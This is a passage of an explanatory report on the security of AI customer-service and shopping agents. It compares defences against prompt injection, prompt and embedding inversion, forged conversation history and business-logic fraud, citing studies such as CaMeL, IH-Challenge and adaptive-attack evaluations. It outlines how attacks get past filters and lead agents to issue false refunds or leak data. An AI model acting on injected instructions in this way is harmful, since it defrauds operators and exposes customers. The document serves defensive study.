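ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published a joint warning about AI shopping agents on 22 September 2026. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that the banks see a risk that agents will ask for card details and type them straight into websites, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. Criminals could also take over an agent, or impersonate an agent or a shop.

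The banks also say it is not clearly settled who bears the loss, and that existing procedures for disputed payments do not include everyone involved in the purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). A traditional card dispute involves the bank, a cardholder and a merchant. When a shopping agent is used, the developer of the model, the company that runs the agent and the owner of a misleading website may each have contributed to the purchase.

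They plan to propose that merchants and banks be told when an agent is involved in a transaction, that developers explain more about how agents decide, and that customers' data be better protected. They also want consumers and merchants to be free to choose among services that work together. These are reasonable precautions, although banks have a commercial interest in which payment methods agents favour. The warning describes expected risks and does not report how much money customers have lost.

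Exposure is growing from a low base. The British retailer John Lewis said the share of searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year. In research by PYMNTS, only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. Agents that only compare products can still recommend a fake shop, but they can't send it money by themselves.

### Why some losses may stay private

The two confirmed losses became public for reasons that would not apply to many attacks. Meta notified state authorities because strangers might have read personal data, and US states require companies to report such exposures. An airline that issued an unpaid ticket or an undeserved refund would often not have to report it, and could accept the loss and fix the software without telling the public.

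The Grok transfer was publicly visible from the start because the instructions were posts on X and the payment was on a public blockchain. If a bank lost the same sum through a private chat, outsiders might find no trace of it.

Some companies may not know they have been victims. Meta discovered the Instagram attack 44 days after it began, on the same day word of the method spread on Telegram. A false refund is harder to notice than a stolen account because nobody complains, and the agent may have recorded a convincing reason for it. Even when a company finds the loss, it may classify the case as ordinary customer fraud. Meta's filing in Maine lists the type of breach as "Other", so a search of official records for attacks on AI systems could easily miss the largest confirmed case.

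## Which defences work, and against which attack?

Ordinary program code is the most reliable defence against business-logic attacks, because a check against the payment ledger gives the same result even if an attacker has misled the model. The most effective defences against context manipulation have been designs that stop untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions, but agents complete fewer ordinary tasks under them. Filters and special training block many known attacks but do much worse against attackers who adapt. In one 2025 test, such attackers raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. The safest defence against model inversion is to keep secrets where the model cannot read them.

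| Defence | Step it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Returning fewer probabilities | Calculating the prompt from logprobs | Inferring it from ordinary replies |
| Keeping secrets out of the prompt | Profiting from a leaked prompt | Rules that customers can work out by trial |
| Deduplication, differential privacy | Memorising a record during training | Everything in the context |
| Access control on embeddings | Obtaining vectors to invert | Insiders and the database host |
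| History held by the server | Forging earlier turns | Lies in genuine turns |
| Source labels | Passing off a stranger's text as the operator's | False claims from genuine sources |
| Instruction ranking | Obeying planted commands | False facts, and some commands |
| CaMeL | Letting outside text choose actions | False values within permitted actions |
| Back-end checks, user permissions | Carrying out a forbidden action | Rules that need judgement |
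| Spending limits, human approval | Large losses | Many small losses, careless approval |

### Limiting what an attacker can read

Inverting a prompt from logprobs requires thousands of values per step, so a service can block this attack by returning only a few and removing the logit-bias setting. These restrictions also hinder developers who use probabilities to measure a model's confidence and logit bias to control its wording. Nazir and colleagues warn operators not to rely on the price of queries or on post-training alone to protect a sensitive prompt.

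Rate limits slow attacks that need many queries, but do little against those that need few. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours at one query a minute. Collecting the logprobs for a single step from a model the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo takes 50,000 queries, which would take about five weeks at that rate. But output2prompt, which infers a prompt from 64 ordinary replies, would need little more than an hour, and someone who asks for the prompt directly needs one query. An attacker with many accounts can also divide the queries between them.

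An operator can scan replies for text copied from the system prompt. Suppose the airline's prompt contains "Send refunds above $200 to a member of staff", and a filter blocks any reply that repeats five consecutive words of it. The reply "I can approve up to two hundred dollars myself, and a colleague handles anything larger" gets through, although it reveals the whole rule. A translation can get through in the same way, because the filter compares text rather than meaning. A filter that compared meanings would catch more leaks, but it would also block honest answers to passengers' questions about refunds. Neither filter helps against an inverter that works from harmless replies.

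A leaked prompt does much less harm if it contains nothing worth stealing, so passwords and access keys belong elsewhere. The airline can also move the $200 limit into its refund function, leaving the prompt with only an instruction to submit each request and report the result. A passenger could still narrow down the limit by asking for $250 and then $150, but the function would reject any request above it.

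Embeddings need the same protection as the emails they represent, since researchers have rebuilt short passages from them almost word for word. The airline's search service should return only passages the user is allowed to read, never the vectors. The airline should also encrypt stored vectors and delete each one along with its email. These measures stop a thief before inversion begins, whereas added noise only makes inversion harder. A company that rents its database usually still has to trust the host, because ordinary search software can compare only unencrypted vectors.

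### Protecting training data

Removing duplicates before training makes a model less likely to memorise repeated passages, although the benefit was small in Nasr's 2023 extraction study. It does not protect a passage that occurs only once, such as one passenger's complaint.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the outcome of training. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes:

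P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails. Smaller values mean stronger protection. Developers usually meet this condition by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

Suppose Maria Keller's chat with the airline contains her six-digit booking number. An attacker who has a model trained without that chat has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the number. If δ is negligible, a privacy budget of ε = 1 limits the chance for a model trained with the chat to 2.7 in a million. With ε = 8, the limit is about 0.3%, because e⁸ is about 2,981. These limits apply to any method of attack, including those not yet invented.

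The protection weakens if the number appears in several chats. For k records, the factor is e^(kε), so ten chats at ε = 1 raise the limit to about 2.2%. The airline would do better to treat all of one passenger's chats as a single record, although this requires more noise.

Differential privacy addresses the objection that critics raised to the warfarin study. It limits what a model reveals about a patient because her record was in the training data, but it doesn't prevent anyone from applying a general medical pattern to her. It also adds noise, which makes the model less accurate. When Fredrikson and co-workers applied it to warfarin dosing, the privacy settings that stopped their attack gave simulated patients a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death. An assistant that answers questions about baggage could tolerate more error. Neither differential privacy nor deduplication protects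 a system prompt or a retrieved email, because the model receives those after training.

### Recording where text came from

Passengers cannot forge conversation history that the airline keeps on its own server. If the browser has to hold the history, the server can attach an authentication code to each turn:

tag = HMAC(key, session, position, role, text)

HMAC is a standard function whose result, called a tag, nobody can compute without the secret key. If a passenger changes a word or relabels her own message as the assistant's, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the history. The server also has to store the latest position in the conversation, because otherwise she could leave out recent turns.

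Some attackers instead type the special markers that separate one speaker's turn from another's. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) tested a defence that encodes these markers as ordinary characters when they appear in untrusted text. On simulated banking tasks with Llama 3.1, attack success fell from 22.5% to 6.7%, while the share of user tasks completed under attack fell only from 26.6% to 24.0%.

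Stored memories need a record of their origin too. If the note that Northway customers pay no change fee carries the label "outside email", code can exclude it from decisions about fees. When software merges several notes, the result should keep the label of the least trusted one. OWASP recommends logging the source, writer and time of every memory write. Those logs would help staff find and delete every memory that came from a malicious sender.

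An authentic label does not make a claim true. Suppose a label establishes that Maria Keller sent an email saying the airline cancelled her flight, and that nobody altered it on the way. She could still be mistaken or lying. Her email is a good reason to check the airline's flight records, but it cannot replace them.

### Training models to rank instructions

Labels help only if the model has learned to rank instructions by their source. Developers train models to do this, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary chat data teaches much the same habit.

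Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version of this ranking. System messages come first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool results. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i. The model should work down the ranking:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

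For example, the airline forbids refunds on its cheapest fares, and a passenger with one of those fares requests a refund and asks for an answer in French. The model should refuse the refund in French, which satisfies both the airline's rule and the language request. If a retrieved email then contains an instruction to refund the fare, the model can't follow both the email and the airline's rule, and it should disregard the email.

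Guo and colleagues taught this rule by having one model write conflicting messages while another learned to resist them. Simple programs graded the answers. The training also included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. The table gives the share of tests in which GPT-5 Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction.

| Test | Before training | After training |
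|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| People adapting their attacks to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| System message against developer's instructions | 86% | 86% |

The method made chat answers modestly worse. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers rated better fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users liked the style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI tested its own method here, but the result in the second row is encouraging because the attackers could adapt, although nearly one attack in eight still worked.

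Ranking instructions has limits that further training may not remove. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that the same text can be data in one context and an instruction in another. The request "please send us the passenger's new arrival time" in a hotel's email is data if the passenger wants a summary, but closer to an instruction if she asks the assistant to deal with the email. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that current models learn fewer than five fixed levels, and that it is unclear whether they can handle more. An airline might want to distinguish its staff, passengers, partner agencies and strangers.

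The ranking also resolves only conflicts between instructions, so it does not help against an email falsely stating that the airline cancelled a flight, which conflicts with no instruction. Fine-tuning can target such claims directly, as in the ElizaOS study, but that study tested only the kind of forgery used in training.

### Stopping outside text from choosing actions

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti et al. (2025), divides the work between two models and a program that supervises them, and does not depend on a model recognising an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains the design and tests it on systems with several agents.

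Suppose a passenger asks an agent to move her flight to the date in her hotel's email.

1. The first model reads her request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that opens the email, extracts a date, finds a flight on that date and changes the booking.
2. The second model reads the email and returns the date. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of which values came from the email, and checks any rules the operator has set before each tool call.

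If the email contains a command to refund a different booking, nothing happens, because the program has no refund step. Under this property, called control-flow integrity, outside text can determine which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add new steps.

CaMeL still lets a false date through, because the program is written to take a date from the email. The operator can add a rule requiring the passenger to confirm any date from an outside source. Without such a rule, CaMeL does not stop the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested at Amazon, in which the agent uses the expected tool with the wrong values.

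Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models, with 949 attack cases each. They set no rules on the values passed to tools. When every agent in the system ran CaMeL separately, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 had no failures even without CaMeL, which they attribute to possible weaknesses in the fixed set of attacks rather than immunity.

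The few remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied outside text into its request to another agent, which then treated the text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, after which no attack succeeded against any of the five models.

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The first model must write the whole program before any data is read, so it cannot adapt to unexpected results and needs an exact description of what each tool will return. The smaller drop for stronger models suggests that the loss may shrink as models improve.

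A more basic limitation for the airline is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a paper from the security company SentinelAI. That suits a personal assistant, whose user needs protection from strangers. In customer service, the user may be the attacker, and CaMeL would still turn a dishonest passenger's request into a program.

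### What happens when attackers adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, using attackers who could adapt and had plenty of computing power. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and most failed more than 90% of the time in the new tests. On a selected set of cases, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in every case.

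*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against a much weaker attacker, who learned only whether each attempt had worked and had six rounds to improve it. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | How it works | Tested by | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
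| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters tool results | Ma and colleagues | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes commands from tool results | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters tool results | Ma and colleagues | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls to a plan, with a model as an extra judge | Ma and colleagues | 2.6% | 6.4% |

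Much of the difference between the two studies comes from the strength of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues also tested PIGuard and reached a 71% success rate, compared with 28.0% here. A success rate against a defence therefore holds only for the attacker that was tested.

Defences that restrict actions worked better than those that look for suspicious text. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for each request, let through 7.7% of adapted attacks on GPT-4o mini and reduced normal task completion by at most seven points. PIGuard and ProtectAI protected less but reduced task completion by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless content that the agent needed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

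An attack's chance of success also depends on how specific the user's request is. With PIGuard in place, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and its details, and 54.2% when the user let outside content determine the action. For the airline, a request like "change my seat to 14C" is much safer than "do whatever the hotel's email asks".

Fixed tests also become easier for newer models to pass, which can make a defence look better than it is. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the attacks selected from an existing benchmark worked on a recent model, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. Agents completed 90% of tasks with PromptArmor but only 27.5% with CaMeL. These rates are all consistent with a test of 40 cases,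 so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks. The new cases were not adapted to each defence, which probably makes PromptArmor look more effective than it is.

### Is a defence worth having if attackers can beat it?

Nasr and colleagues think filters are still useful, because they stop some unskilled and opportunistic attackers. A defence can also make an attack unprofitable. If each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth g, the attack pays only when:

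p × g > c

Suppose a false refund is worth $180 and each attempt costs $2, mostly for a new account. At a success rate of 8.5%, an attempt brings in $15.30 on average, a profit of $13.30. At 0.5%, it brings in $0.90, a loss of $1.10.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that produced those two rates. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Attacking was easier than in real life because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Gray Swan has repeated the competition regularly, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

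The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of working attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, the attacker would need eight. The stronger model therefore greatly increases the number of attempts needed, but it does not keep out an attacker who can keep trying.

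The cost argument is weakest when attackers can reuse a successful method. The $2 in the example pays for one independent attempt, but someone who has found a reliable method can repeat it with a high success rate or sell it. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Raising the attacker's cost is still worthwhile against small frauds, especially if staff monitor failed attempts and honest customers hardly notice the defence, but it is a poor reason to let a model authorise a $50,000 payment by itself.

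### Putting business rules into code

Code can enforce a business rule if and only if the rule compares facts that the operator already holds. This covers the airline's unpaid-ticket problem and most rules about identity, price and the order of steps. Other rules depend on what somebody deserves or intended, which no database field records.

| Question | What code can decide | What needs judgement |
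|---|---|---|
| May this person change the booking? | Whether she is logged in and the booking is hers | Whether a thief is using her account |
| Has she paid? | Whether the ledger shows a cleared, unused payment that covers the fare | Nothing, unless she disputes the record |
| Is the price right? | Whether it matches the price list | Whether to match a competitor's offer |
| Did staff approve the refund? | Whether an approval exists for this booking and amount | Whether staff should have approved it |
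| Does a bereavement justify a waiver? | Whether she has submitted a document | Whether the document is genuine and relevant |
| Does a complaint deserve a goodwill refund? | Whether the sum is within the limit | Whether the service was bad enough |

To enforce rules about the order of steps, the back end can store each booking's state and let the model request changes but not write the state directly.

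These checks are only as good as the conditions programmers write, as the bug behind the Instagram takeovers shows. But a programmer can test an address comparison thoroughly and fix it permanently, while nobody can test every sentence that might persuade a model.

An assistant should have only the permissions of the person making the request. When Maria Keller asks for her bookings, the airline's code should take her customer number from her login and add it to the database query. If the model supplies the number, an attacker can get it to supply another one. With the number fixed by code, the assistant can retrieve only what Maria Keller could have seen herself, even if it is misled. This design would have stopped Tenable's travel agent from disclosing other customers' card details. It takes some development work and rules out a few convenient functions, such as changing a companion's separate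 booking, unless the companion has given permission.

User permissions don't help when customers are allowed to make a request, but not on the terms they ask for. To prevent a price change like the one in Tenable's test, the airline should give the model a tool that changes only the date and have ordinary code calculate the new price.

For a goodwill refund, the model may judge reasonably well whether a complaint is serious, but code should limit how much a mistake can cost. Suppose the airline allows $50 per refund. A passenger could claim $50 every week, so the limit has to apply to her total refunds for the year. A fraudster with 1,000 accounts could still collect $50,000, so the airline also needs a daily limit across all passengers. If that limit is $2,000, the fraud would take at least 25 days, which gives staff time to notice. However, some honest passengers will miss out on refunds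 because they complain after the day's money has run out. OWASP similarly recommends limiting the number of tool calls for each agent and session, with stricter limits for agents that read untrusted content.

Above those limits, a person can decide. But employees who see too many requests start approving them without reading. If the airline had 1,000 refund requests a day and each took two minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 33 hours of work. Reviewing only the largest 5% would take 100 minutes. Tallam and Miller propose no confirmation for reading low-risk information, quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files that rely on untrusted data, and full approval for payments or outgoing emails.

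The reviewer also has to see the right evidence. If the airline's employee reads only the assistant's summary, a false record that misleads the assistant can mislead the employee too. The approval screen should show the ledger entry, the fare rules and the original message, including any part that the normal display hides. The approval should apply only to the booking and amount on the screen, so that nobody can use it for a different refund later.
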